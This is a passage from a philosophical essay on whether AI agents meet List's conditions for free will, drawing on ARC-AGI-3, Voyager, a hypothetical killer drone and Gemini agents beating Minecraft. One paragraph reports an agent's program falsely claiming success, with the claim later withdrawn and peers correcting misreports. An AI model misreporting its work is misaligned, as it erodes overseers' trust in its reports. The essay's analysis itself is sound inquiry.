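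Failures can mislead us too. If the message is no longer in the agent's memory, the agent has lost the belief, and the test doesn't measure its ability to combine that belief with a new goal. We can check whether it still has the belief by asking it when the Leeds branch is shut. If it answers correctly but still books the delivery for Friday, it is in the same position as Ben, and we should see whether a reminder helps. Sheba's case suggests that we should also present the task in a different form before concluding that the agent can't do it.

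We want to know whether the new fact changes what the agent does, so the booking is stronger evidence than an LLM's answer about what follows from the fact, though asking would be easier. Hurley credited people with general concepts partly because of what they can say. An LLM can talk about almost anything, but the Gemma models that played the slot-machine game often reasoned correctly and then made a choice that didn't match their reasoning.

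### Unfamiliar games

Another way to test generality is to put a system in an unfamiliar setting. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to find out what its moves do and what counts as winning, and scores higher for using fewer moves. People can solve all of the games. The best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent at release, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model of that name had reached 30.16 per cent by 24 July.

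The foundation's post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness does not favour any company's models, and the foundation uses the Standard score for comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the information available to it at each step.

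The Next Web reported this under the headline "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Whether that is a criticism depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent includes everything we need to mention to explain its behaviour, then each harness is part of an agent, and the two scores belong to two different agents. It is fair for an agent to have a better memory, but it would be unfair for the harness to contain hints about the games, because then its designers would have done some of the reasoning, as the makers of the robot with eight responses did.

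The two scores also resemble Sheba's results with sweets and numerals. The model may have been capable of the reasoning in the games it played badly, despite the lower score, but the higher score does not show that it could keep track of what it had learned without help.

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that a system can form new beliefs about an unfamiliar setting and use them to reach a goal there. Stored responses are unlikely to explain such scores unless the system has trained on very similar games. Low scores are poor evidence of a lasting limit, because the best score under comparable conditions rose from below one per cent to 62.7 per cent in about six months.

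The scores are much weaker evidence about whether a system can combine beliefs and desires across domains. Each game is self-contained, so a system could play all of them perfectly without using anything from one game in another. Its aim, if it has one, is always to win the game it is playing, so the games don't test whether it can combine its beliefs with different desires. They also leave out most of what people reason about, such as promises, illness and what other people know. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, but the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that the model is AGI.

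A small change to the benchmark would make it a better test of domain-generality. In one game, a player looking for a key might discover that striped tiles collapse after two steps. In a later game with different rules for winning, the same player might have to escape a pursuer, with a few striped tiles near the exit. A player that could apply its earlier discovery to this new goal would lead the pursuer across them.

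## Testing for alternatives and control in a programmed system

A player that leads its pursuer across the striped tiles has made good use of what it knows. But if the player is a program, it will do the same thing whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs, so it is hard to see how it could have run straight for the exit instead. Someone who thinks the player has free will might reply that it could have, in some sense worth caring about, or that it doesn't matter whether it could. We begin with the second reply because, if it is right, we can skip the harder question of whether the player could have done otherwise.

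### Whether a free agent needs alternatives

People who want to escape blame often say that they had no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) treats such excuses as appeals to the principle that we are responsible for an action only if we could have avoided it. Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) argued that this principle is false. The surgeon whose device would have forced a yes vote, but never had to, comes from a variant of Frankfurt's counterexample, which he developed from cases of ordinary threats.

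Suppose Jones decides to do something for reasons of his own, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat frightens him so much that he forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is not responsible for the action. But Jones might instead act only because of his earlier decision, while knowing that he would otherwise have given in to the threat. In that case the threat did not influence him, so it does not excuse him.

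One could object that Jones still had an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and suffered the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man called Black, who can tell what Jones is about to decide and will use a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain to prevent a decision Black dislikes. Like the surgeon's device, Black never has to intervene, and Jones seems fully responsible. Frankfurt concluded that a person is responsible for what he did unless he did it solely because he could not have done otherwise.

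Black needs a way to know what Jones will decide, and Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch before he chooses one of the options. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the common reply that Jones keeps a "flicker of freedom" because the sign is something he does and could have avoided. This is a very weak alternative, since people don't normally choose whether to twitch. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism but rejects Frankfurt's defense of it. It argues that his stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the commonsense view that responsibility requires alternatives.

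Frankfurt noted that a programmed machine could take Black's place, and an artificial agent could also take Jones's. Suppose the campus robot has a monitor that would override any decision to use the north path. The robot chooses the chapel path because it is dry, and the monitor never intervenes. The robot could not have taken the north path, but removing the monitor would restore that option without changing the software that made the choice. The lack of an alternative on one occasion is therefore weak evidence about whether a system has the capacity to choose.

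Even if Black watched every decision of Jones's life, Jones would still be weighing options that he would have had without Black. So the example doesn't show that an agent could be free if its own way of deciding never involved more than one option. We still need to know whether a programmed system's way of deciding involves more than one option.

### Luther's options and his convictions

List says that Luther was able to recant but unwilling to. *Two intuitions about free will* (Rabinowicz and List, 2014) expresses this in a formal model. The model represents an agent's life as a history, which is a series of states over time. A history branches wherever the same past can continue in more than one way. Luther's branched at Worms in 1521, where he could recant or reaffirm his views. The model also includes an endorsement function, which takes the history so far and picks out the continuations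 that the agent endorses. For Luther, it picked out only those in which he reaffirmed his views.

On this model, Luther could have done otherwise, but he endorsed none of the alternatives. Rabinowicz and List argue that free will may require having alternatives and endorsing what one does, but does not require endorsing any of the alternatives. Decision theory similarly distinguishes feasible actions from rational ones. If the robot scores the chapel path at 7, the north path at 4 and the lake path at 2, all three are feasible and only the chapel path is rational. It would be strange to say that the robot lacked a choice because one path was clearly better.

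The model also covers agents that have alternatives but cannot fully endorse any of them. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, Sophie has to choose which of her children to save, and she endorses neither option. Other agents are torn between different standards, as an LLM agent may be when its hidden instructions conflict with its user's request. Still others can foresee that they will later reject any plan they adopt now.

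A critic could object that if Luther's past left both branches open, he might have recanted with exactly the same convictions, and it was only luck that he didn't. Rabinowicz and List reply that a cause need not guarantee its effect, so Luther's convictions could have caused his refusal without making it inevitable. Rabinowicz (2024), in a sequel also called *Two intuitions about free will*, still thinks this reply is on the right track but says it needs elaboration.

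It can be hard in practice to tell an unwilling agent from one that is unable to choose. Luther, who did not recant, would presumably have done so if someone had convinced him that he had misread the Bible, whereas no argument will get the man who is terrified of lifts to step into one. We can test a machine the same way, by changing its reasons. If a coding agent never deletes files, we could show it that a file is a duplicate and that the disk is full. If it then deletes the file, it was able to all along. If no reason ever has any effect, we should doubt that deleting files is among its options.

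### McCarthy's "I can, but I won't"

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that useful robots would need to be able to represent "I can, but I won't", a phrase he credited to four-year-old Sarah McCarthy. McCarthy (2000) defined "can" in a way that applies even to a deterministic machine. He pictured the world as a set of connected units that send one another signals. To find out what a unit can do, we imagine disconnecting its outputs and sending any signals we like in their place. The unit can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would bring it about, regardless of what determines the signals it will actually send.

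His example has three units, all of which start in state 0:

- Unit 1 adds 1 to its own state at each step. It sends the signal 2 when its state is 0, and the signal 1 after that.
- Unit 2 adds to its own state the signal from unit 1 and twice the signal from unit 3.
- Unit 3 stays in state 0 and sends the signal 0.

If a₂(t) is unit 2's state at time t, and s₁(t) and s₃(t) are the signals from units 1 and 3, then:

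a₂(t + 1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t) + 2s₃(t)

If we don't intervene, unit 2 goes from 0 to 0 + 2 + 0 = 2, then to 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, and keeps rising, so it is never in state 1. If we disconnect unit 1's output and send unit 2 the signal 1 instead at the start, unit 2 goes to 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. Unit 1 can therefore put unit 2 in state 1, although it never does without intervention.

If we disconnect unit 3's output instead, unit 1 still sends 2 at the start, so unit 2 reaches at least state 2. Unit 2's state never falls because no signal is negative, so unit 3 cannot put it in state 1. Although the system has only one possible future, we can still distinguish what a unit can't do from what it can do but won't.

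McCarthy argued that this is roughly the right notion of "can" for a robot that decides by reasoning. The robot has not yet worked out what it will do, so it should treat a result as possible if some sequence of its outputs would achieve it. If the surroundings are uncertain, we can ask whether a fixed sequence would work whatever happens, or whether some machine in the robot's place could succeed by reacting to what happens. No fixed sequence of movements will reliably get a robot through a gate that may be open or shut, but a robot that looks at the gate first may get through.

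The answer also depends on where we cut. If we cut a person's connection to the world at the joints, he can jump over a building, because some set of joint movements would do it. If we cut at the nerves, we take account of his muscles, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned to. McCarthy also imagined an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain. If we cut there, a man who doesn't know the President's private number cannot dial it. McCarthy thought all these notions of "can" were useful and that we should not look for a single best one.

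None of these cuts helps with the man who is terrified of lifts. Each implies that he can step into the lift, because the right movements, nerve signals or decision would get him there, but he is unable to make that decision. Partly for this reason, *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2012) rejects accounts based on what an agent would do if he tried. It also rejects accounts based on general dispositions, since a pianist may be disposed to play a sonata flawlessly but freeze at an audition. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) defend a conditional account that they say avoids the usual criticisms. For a machine, we can supplement McCarthy's test by changing the machine's reasons, as with the coding agent and the duplicate file.

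McCarthy's definition is also very easy to satisfy. Unit 1 satisfies it even though it is just a counter. So does a thermostat, which can keep a house uncomfortably hot because some sequence of switching on and off would do it. On his view, what an agent can do depends on its position in the world and not on what is inside it. He observed that East Germany denied its citizens choices in this sense, without affecting any freedom they might get from quantum mechanics. We can therefore use the definition to work out what options an agent would have in a given position, but not whether the thing in that position is an agent.

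### Having options and knowing about them

McCarthy distinguished having choices from knowing that one has them. A chess program usually has many moves available, but it scores them one at a time and compares only the scores. A human player also thinks about the whole set of moves. She may notice that her opponent's position is "cramped", with few moves that are not disastrous, and try to keep it that way. A robot that could think about its own options like this might realise that it had too few and arrange to have more next time.

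McCarthy concluded that free will comes in degrees. A car has none, a chess program has a little because it considers alternatives, and a human being has a lot. List denies that the chess program has free will, but he is asking whether we need to describe it as choosing at all, while McCarthy is grading how richly a system handles its choices.

An LLM can often list its options when asked, but its behaviour is better evidence that it uses this knowledge. Suppose a travel agent program has to buy a ticket before its user has confirmed the dates. If it pays slightly more for a ticket that can be changed, and buys the cheaper one when the dates are certain, its choices depend on what it will be able to do later. That is a fairly advanced kind of free will on McCarthy's scale, even if the program is deterministic.

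### A fork in a deterministic machine

McCarthy's definition concerns what would happen if a machine's outputs were different. List makes the stronger demand that doing otherwise be possible for the agent as it actually is. He accepts that a fixed program leaves only one possible next step if we describe the machine in full physical detail, but argues that more than one may be possible when we describe it as an agent.

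An invented robot shows how this can happen. It has four microstates, which are complete descriptions of its circuits, and a fixed rule determines which one comes next. As an agent, it has only two states: docked at its charger or out on a delivery. In both microstates 1 and 2, the robot is docked and has the same beliefs and desires. The two differ only in a stray digit in its memory.

| Microstate now | Agent-level state now | Next microstate | Next agent-level state |
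|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Docked | 2 | Docked |
| 2 | Docked | 3 | Out |
| 3 | Out | 1 | Docked |
| 4 | Out | 2 | Docked |

Every microstate has exactly one successor, so the robot is deterministic at the level of its circuits. But at the agent level, being docked has two possible successors, because a docked robot may stay docked or go out depending on its microstate. Being out has only one. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List uses a larger diagram to make the same point, that a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another.

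A robot this simple soon has no forks left, because anyone who knew the table and recorded when the robot was docked could work out its microstate within two steps. After that, its recorded past would have only one possible continuation. Real machines have far more microstates, so a record of what they did as agents would not normally be enough to identify their microstate.

### Whether the fork is only ignorance

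One objection is that the robot never really had two options. It was in microstate 1 or microstate 2 all along, and we said it might stay or go only because we didn't know which. McCarthy gave this kind of account of a human playing chess against a computer. Martians with enough computing power could follow the electronics and predict the program's move, but the human may be able to say only that it will make one of two moves. McCarthy called the human's view an approximation.

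List replies first that we should take seriously whatever our best explanations at each level require, and explanations of behaviour require agents with several options. Second, he says the objection only repeats that the robot is deterministic at the lower level, which he has already accepted. Indeterminism at the agent level means that the *agent-level* state does not settle what comes next, and in the table it doesn't. Third, he says there may be no lowest level at which to settle the matter. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent.

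Several philosophers remain unconvinced by List's account, which would fail if determinism at the physical level ruled out doing otherwise at the agent level. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) offers a simple probabilistic model that he says shows it does, given assumptions List is committed to. *Compatibilist libertarianism* uses the "atomic slit case" to argue that physical information is relevant to what an agent can do.

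Suppose an engineer wants the invented robot to deliver a parcel immediately, and reads from its memory that it is in microstate 1. She then has good reason not to expect the parcel right away. List can reply that she is now asking about circuits rather than agents, but she wanted to know what this robot could do now, and its microstate seems relevant to that.

*No easy compatibilism* explains why people find List's approach attractive. Earlier compatibilists who kept the ability to do otherwise had to deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws of nature are, which many philosophers find unacceptable. List's approach is meant to avoid both denials. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, defends compatibilism differently. He argues that "possible" means different things in different contexts, and that determinism allows the kind of possibility free will requires. He calls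 List's agent-level view questionable, so one can reject the argument from levels and still be a compatibilist.

The fork in the table also has little to do with choosing, because whether the robot goes out depends on a stray digit and not on anything it wants. Similarly, the description "someone tosses a coin" leaves both heads and tails open, even if the exact force of the toss determines the result. List agrees that free will requires more than branching. He distinguishes randomness from having options, and he thinks the sciences of human behaviour attribute options to people.

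That distinction is right, but it suggests that the options matter more than the branching. We can test whether a machine has options by checking whether several actions are available to it, whether it compares them, and whether it would choose differently for a different reason. A deterministic system can pass all these tests. An incompatibilist will not find them sufficient, but she would say the same of a human who passed them in a deterministic world.

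### Measuring control in forty trials

List's remaining condition is causal control. As with the committee member's vote, two statements must be true of the intention behind an action:

1. If the agent did not have the intention, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had the intention in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

Suppose an experimenter runs forty trials with a delivery robot that has settled on the chapel path. In twenty trials, chosen at random, she leaves this intention in place. In the other twenty, she replaces it with an intention to take the north path, without changing the robot's goal or map.

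| | Took the chapel path | Took another path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapel intention left in place | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Chapel intention replaced | 3 | 17 | 20 |

The robot took the chapel path in 18 of 20 trials (90 per cent) with the intention and in 3 of 20 (15 per cent) without it. It therefore avoided the path in 85 per cent of trials without the intention. Both statements are well supported, and having the intention raised how often the robot took the path by 75 percentage points.

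The five exceptions need explaining. Perhaps a van blocked the chapel path twice and a fallen tree blocked the north path three times. If so, the circumstances in those trials were not similar in the relevant sense, and the trials do not count against the robot's control. But the experimenter should decide what counts as similar before she starts, because otherwise she could explain away any failure.

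She also has to change the intention herself, not just observe it. A robot could be built so that rain causes one program to write "chapel path" in a log and a separate circuit to steer toward the chapel. The log would match the robot's route every day without affecting it. Changing the log at random would show that it had no effect on the route.

### Why the code does not replace the intention

Someone might object that the robot's circuits fully explain its movements, leaving nothing for its intention to cause. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made a similar argument about brains and minds. List replies, as he would about the committee member's neurons, that the exact physical state is usually too specific to count as the cause.

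We can check this in the forty trials. Suppose one exact pattern of memory occurred in four of them, all with the chapel intention in place, and the robot took the chapel path all four times, or 100 per cent. If the robot took the chapel path in 21 trials altogether, it did so in 17 of the 36 trials without the pattern, or about 47 per cent. The pattern may be enough to produce the action, but the robot often performs the action without it. The robot takes the chapel path much less often when the intention is absent.

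A critic could group all the memory patterns that store an intention to take the chapel path. The group would score exactly as well as the intention, but only because this robot has the intention by having one of those patterns. The circuits therefore do not compete with the intention.

List also uses the idea of a control variable, something we can change to produce systematic changes in something else, such as the setting of a volume knob. On this view, the best control variables for human actions are psychological, because we can usually influence people more effectively by giving them information or motives than by interfering with their neurons. Engineers can test whether the same is true of an artificial agent, because they can change its circuits and software as well as the information it acts on.

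### Changing an internal state in an AI system

List proposes this standard for AI systems but describes no experiment that applies it to one. The studies of the Othello model and of Claude's rhymes used the right method, since the researchers changed an internal state and watched what the model did. To test for control by an intention, we would need to do the same with an agent that has settled on a course of action. For a coding agent that is about to edit a login file, the test might go like this:

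1. Record the model's internal activity in many runs where it has settled on the login file, and in many others where it has settled on the payment file. Look for a difference that is consistent across different wordings.
2. Start new runs in which the agent has settled on the login file, and divide them at random into three groups. Leave one group alone, replace the login pattern with the payment pattern in another, and make an unrelated change of the same size in the third.
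3. Record which file the agent edits, and not just which one it says it will edit.
4. Check that it still has the same information about both files, since otherwise we may have changed a belief and not an intention.
5. Repeat the test with other programs and with obstacles in the way.

If the payment pattern sends the agent to the payment file and the unrelated change does not, the state we replaced affects the action. If the agent also wrote its plan in its notes, we should remove the notes or edit them to match the payment pattern. Otherwise the agent may read the old plan and go back to the login file, which would show only that the intention is stored in two places.

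A positive result still would not prove that the state is an intention, because a state can control behavior without being anything like an intention. A thermostat's setting, for example, controls what the thermostat does. The pattern we found might simply make the model more likely to write the word "payment". To test for intention separately, we would need to lock the payment file and see whether the agent looks for another way to make the same repair.

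### Predictable agents

A system can be free even if others can predict what it will do. List, for example, prefers non-alcoholic drinks and orders one whenever he goes to a restaurant. He still chooses his drink, and his friends can predict his choice because they know his reasons.

An artificial agent may be much more predictable than a person. An engineer can copy it, give the copy the same inputs and random numbers, and see what the copy does. But if the agent decides by comparing its options, the copy has to compare them too. The engineer predicts the decision by having the copy make it first, which doesn't show that the original makes no decision.

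Neuroscience has raised a similar worry about people. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet and his colleagues found that brain activity preparing for a movement began before people were aware of intending to move. List replies that people can still stop after this activity has begun, so it is not what makes the difference to whether they move. The biologist Brembs (2013), in *Flashback*, argues that even perfect prediction from brain activity would not threaten free will, because the brain activity is our own decision-making in progress. The same reply could be made if researchers learn to read an LLM agent's next action from its internal activity before it announces a decision.

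Unpredictability is also poor evidence of freedom. Nobody can predict a roulette wheel, yet it makes no choices. We can't predict much of what a large neural network will do without running it, but this shows only that the network is complicated.

Some researchers give randomness an important role. Brembs praises a proposal by the physicist Hans Briegel for robots that use "projective simulation". Their flexible memory lets them simulate situations similar, but not identical, to ones they have met. Rules govern how the robots generate these simulations, but with some randomness, which Briegel regards as a source of genuine spontaneity. McCarthy, by contrast, thought that making a system random, quantum-mechanical or chaotic makes no difference to whether it has free will.

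McCarthy seems right about free will itself, though randomness can still be useful to an agent. A robot that imagines some situations at random may think of an option it would otherwise have missed, which gives it more to choose from when it compares its options and acts on the result. But if it also selects its actions at random, its goals have less influence on what it does.

### Random sampling from a language model

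LLMs often give different answers to the same question, which can look like choosing. The variation comes from sampling, which is how the software picks each next word from the model's probabilities. Suppose a robot controlled by an LLM has written "I will take the", and the model gives "north" a probability of 50 per cent, "chapel" 30, "lake" 15 and "canal" 5. Keshet lists the usual ways of selecting the next word:

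- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, "north".
- Temperature makes the probabilities more or less even. A temperature of 0.5 squares each one and rescales them, which raises "north" to about 68 per cent.
- Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words. If k is 2, "north" has a 62.5 per cent chance and "chapel" 37.5.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold. At 90 per cent it keeps "north", "chapel" and "lake".

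If the software draws "north" on one run and "chapel" on the next, the only difference may be a random number, and the robot may have found no new reason to prefer the chapel path. Keshet is therefore right that the draw itself is not a choice. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but it would be odd if changing this setting took away an agent's free will.

The argument from levels does not make sampling a choice either. Computers usually generate "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting number called a seed. The seed is part of the machine's microstate but not of its beliefs or desires, so the same agent-level state can lead to either path, as with the docked robot. The system therefore has more than one possible path at the agent level, but this is the randomness that List distinguishes from having options.

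Some reasoning systems generate several possible answers and select one. Keshet considers this more like statistical selection than deliberation. That seems fair if the system just picks its most frequent answer. It seems less clearly fair if the system compares plans by how well each would achieve its goal, and would pick a different plan if the goal changed. The process may still be statistical, but the system is also doing what we would expect of an agent comparing its options.

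To see how much sampling matters, we could run the coding agent twenty times from the same point with different seeds. If it edits the login file in nineteen runs and only its wording varies between them, sampling affects how it describes its work but has little effect on what it does. If it edits the login file ten times and the payment file ten times, sampling probably determines which file it edits.

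Even then, the agent might form an intention after the draw. Someone who can't decide between two restaurants may toss a coin, book a table based on the result and arrange her evening around the booking. She chose the restaurant by chance, but she now intends to go there. Likewise, if an LLM agent happens to draw "payment", then plans its work around the payment file and finds ways past obstacles, it may have an intention that controls what it does from then on.

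## Three systems assessed: a Minecraft agent, a military drone and a coding agent

Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, thinks some AI systems already have free will. In a 2025 paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, he applied List's three conditions to an LLM agent that plays Minecraft and to an imaginary assassin drone, and concluded that both meet them. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he thinks the result applies broadly to current LLM agents.

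To see whether he is right, we apply the checks to his two cases and to a newer system, a general-purpose coding agent from Google DeepMind. DeepMind's researchers also tried their agent on Minecraft, which makes it easy to compare with his first case.

### How Voyager chooses a task

A Minecraft player starts with nothing in a world made of blocks, gathers materials and makes better and better tools. The game has no set goal. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described an agent that explored this world without human help. GPT-4, an LLM that OpenAI released that year, wrote short programs for the agent, and a software library called Mineflayer turned them into movements. Voyager received all its information about the game as text.

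It worked in a cycle:

1. The task proposer asks GPT-4 what to do next. The prompt describes Voyager's position, health, possessions and surroundings, and lists the tasks it has completed and failed. It also states an ultimate goal, "to discover as many diverse things as possible", and warns against choosing anything too hard. In a desert, Voyager might collect sand and cactus before looking for iron.
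2. Voyager searches its skill library, which stores the programs that have worked so far, for the five most relevant to the task.
3. GPT-4 writes a new program, using the old ones where they help, and Voyager runs it.
4. The game sends back the result. In one case Voyager learned that it needed two more planks to make sticks. In another it tried to make an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, received an error message and made a wooden axe instead.
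5. A second copy of GPT-4, the critic, judges whether the task has succeeded and suggests improvements if it hasn't. A successful program goes into the library. After four failed rounds, Voyager asks for a different task.

Voyager performed well for a 2023 agent. In 160 rounds of prompting, it found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents that Wang and colleagues tested. It made wooden tools after an average of 6 rounds and iron tools after 21. AutoGPT, the only other agent to make either, needed 92 and 135 rounds. Voyager made diamond tools in only one of its three runs. The other agents were not designed for Minecraft, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them, so the comparison may overstate Voyager's advantage.

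The researchers then emptied Voyager's inventory, put it in a new world and asked for four items it had not been asked for before, including a compass and a golden sword. It made each item in all three attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without its library, it was slower and failed to make a diamond pickaxe in one attempt. AutoGPT made none of the four items by itself, but with Voyager's library it made a compass in two of three attempts.

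### Voyager under the checks

The agent here is the whole Voyager system, and GPT-4 alone is a poor candidate. GPT-4 answered each prompt separately, sometimes as proposer and sometimes as critic, and kept no memory of its own between prompts. To explain why Voyager went looking for iron, we have to mention the stone tools it had already made, the list of past tasks and the stated goal.

Voyager had states that worked like beliefs. It treated acacia axes as something it could make, acted accordingly, and changed course when the game showed that it couldn't. The game gave it much of its information directly, such as what it was carrying. Its goal of discovering new things also worked like a desire, because it made some tasks preferable to others.

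Voyager's current task worked like a short-range intention. Voyager kept the task fixed for up to four rounds while it changed the program, and it looked for the means, such as planks to make sticks. But Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal lasts until the agent believes that it has succeeded or never will, whereas Voyager would drop a task after the fourth failure even if it were one plank short. It also settled nothing beyond the current task, so it could gather wood today without any plan to build a house with it tomorrow.

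Voyager fails the moderate standard of domain-generality. GPT-4 has information about almost every subject, but Voyager could use that information only to discover things in Minecraft. *VoyagerVision* (2025) points out that Voyager could not manage building tasks because it lacked vision. Its skills did carry over to a new world and new items, so it was not just repeating stored responses, and in Hurley's terms it occupied one fairly large island.

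The Minecraft agent had alternatives, since many tasks were open to it at any moment and a change in its surroundings or possessions could change which one it chose. We don't know how many tasks GPT-4 considered before naming one, because it was prompted for the next task and not for a comparison. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the randomness from GPT-4's sampling, but under McCarthy's definition there can still be things that a deterministic system can do but won't.

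The trial with the four new items is also a good test of control. The researchers replaced the task Voyager would have set itself with one of their own, and used GPT-4 to break the new task into smaller steps. Voyager made the item it was assigned, whether a compass or a golden sword. A stricter experiment would also record how often Voyager made a compass while trying to make the sword, although a compass is hard to make by accident.

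### Martela's argument

Martela summarises his reasoning in the paper's abstract, which appears in Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. An entity has free will if it meets List's three conditions.
2. We find out whether it does by observing it and asking whether we need to assume so in order to understand and predict its behaviour.
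3. The "best (and only viable)" explanation of what Voyager and the drone do assumes that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions.
4. They therefore have "functional free will".

He adds that this doesn't show that they are conscious or that they have what he calls physical free will, in which intentions alter physical chains of cause and effect.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, and List's account of intentional explanation helps show why Martela finds it convincing. When we explain an action in this way, we assume that the agent had several options, evaluated them against its goals and chose one on that basis. We can then explain why it did one thing and not another. For example, we can say that Voyager mined iron instead of fighting a zombie because it wanted new items, had stone tools and had never made anything from iron, an explanation nobody could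 extract from the billions of multiplications inside GPT-4.

However, Voyager's design also explains some of what it does. Someone who knows about the limit of four rounds can predict that Voyager will abandon a task when it is one plank short, while someone who knows only its goals would expect it to fetch the plank. But we can't predict from the design which task Voyager will choose next, so we need both explanations. Martela seems right that much of what Voyager does is best explained in terms of goals, but calling this the "only viable" explanation is too strong.

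According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he relies on outside observation because, he says, we can't really observe anything from the inside. We can't observe another creature's experience, if it has any, but a programmer can open Voyager's prompts, read them and change them. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that anyone assessing whether a system is an agent has to consider its architecture as well as its behaviour. That seems better advice for software, since systems with different architectures can behave the same way for a long time.

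### The drone

Spitenik, Martela's imaginary killer drone, has the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft, according to Aalto University.

Suppose someone sends such a drone to kill a general. The general's car turns off the expected road, and the drone follows. When the car enters a tunnel, the drone flies to the far end and waits. It is natural to say that the drone wants to kill the general and believes he will come out there.

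But at least two designs could produce this flight. One drone has a model of the road network, works out where the car could reappear, compares the places where it could wait and picks the best. The other follows its makers' rule for lost targets: fly to the next exit and circle for ten minutes. If both drones then receive a report that a landslide has blocked the tunnel, the one with the model can go back to the entrance, while the other keeps circling. Until the report arrives, an observer on the ground could explain either drone's flight equally well in terms of beliefs and desires.

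With a real drone, we could send the report and see what happened. Spitenik has only the abilities its author gives it, so we can't discover anything about it by experiment. The example still shows that List's conditions don't exclude weapons, though not that any existing weapon meets them.

The drone may also be only part of the agent. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) reports that armed forces are increasingly using LLM agents to analyse intelligence, combine data from different sources and manage battles. If such an agent picked the target and the route, and the drone only flew there, the drone would be more like an arm than a whole agent, and we should run the checks on the larger system.

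### List's objection to "functional" free will

List considers Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own, but he rejects the distinction between functional and physical free will and would call the functional kind simply "free will". He worries that the distinction makes functional free will sound like a lesser kind. On his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind.

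I think Martela is right about this. He doesn't claim that Voyager's intentions alter physical chains of cause and effect, but many sceptics doubt that human intentions do either. If "functional" is meant to suggest that people have something more, we need to know what it is and how anyone could tell that we have it.

List is also more cautious than Martela about current systems. He sets out criteria that an AI system would have to meet to have free will, but does not claim that any existing system meets them.

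### Four coding agents and a dragon

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four copies of a coding agent into a newly generated world. The agent runs on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, and neither was built for Minecraft. Like Voyager, the copies acted by writing programs for Mineflayer and reading the text that came back. Each had its own computer, its usual tools for software work, private notes, and notes shared with the others.

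The team's objective was to defeat the Ender Dragon, which requires a long series of steps in three different regions of the game. It succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. Players who die in Minecraft come back but drop what they were carrying. This account comes from DeepMind and covers only one run, although the game server's log recorded the win.

The researchers set the objective and difficulty level, and instructed the agents to check the results of their actions, build reusable tools, record lessons and report honestly. They gave no strategy, assigned no roles and did not intervene during the run.

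The agents decided the rest, starting with how to divide the work. Ten minutes in, one called janesick proposed a plan, and another, auratian, answered with a different one. They soon had roles, with gyldenia looking for food and supplies, bulicame digging for diamonds, janesick making tools and auratian preparing a portal to the next region.

The agents also corrected false statements. One of auratian's programs reported a success that had not happened, and auratian withdrew the claim two minutes later. One second after burning to death, janesick reported returning with twelve portions of blaze powder, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction. The agents were comparing what they and others had said with what had happened, which an agent that only produced plausible remarks about Minecraft would have had little reason to do. This is good evidence that they had beliefs.

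The evidence of intention is better here than for Voyager. To find the dragon, the team needed twelve objects called Eyes of Ender, which require blaze powder. The agents took more than six hours to bring any powder back, partly because of janesick's accident and partly because a monster's fireball destroyed some dropped items. They wrote new rules for avoiding such losses and kept going. Later auratian drowned while carrying all twelve eyes. The game deletes dropped items after a time, so janesick and auratian told bulicame where the eyes were and when they would disappear, and bulicame collected them two and a half minutes before then.

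The agents kept their aims for hours while changing their methods, and they relied on one another's plans, much as Bratman says people do. They also wrote down what they had to remember, because the software shortens an agent's context when it gets too long. Nobody altered these notes to see whether the agents would follow the new version, so we don't know how far the plans in them guided the agents. But the agents got around many different obstacles, some very odd, which a system that merely predicted its own next step would not have needed to do.

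One episode helps show whether the agents had alternatives. They normally tried to stay alive, but then the dragon got stuck, and they had learned that it would reset if every player left the region. All four jumped into the void within six minutes, knowing that they would return to their beds in another part of the game. So they had been able to jump all along, and did it once they had a reason to. List drew the same distinction between being unwilling and being unable in Luther's case.

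Their control is harder to judge. The agents' actions usually fitted their stated plans, and their behaviour changed when their beliefs did. For example, they started attacking the crystals on top of the region's pillars after auratian realised that these were healing the dragon. But DeepMind's account doesn't include a test in which someone replaced an agent's intention and observed the result, as Wang and colleagues in effect did with Voyager's task. I expect the newer agents would pass such a test.

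### How general the coding agent is

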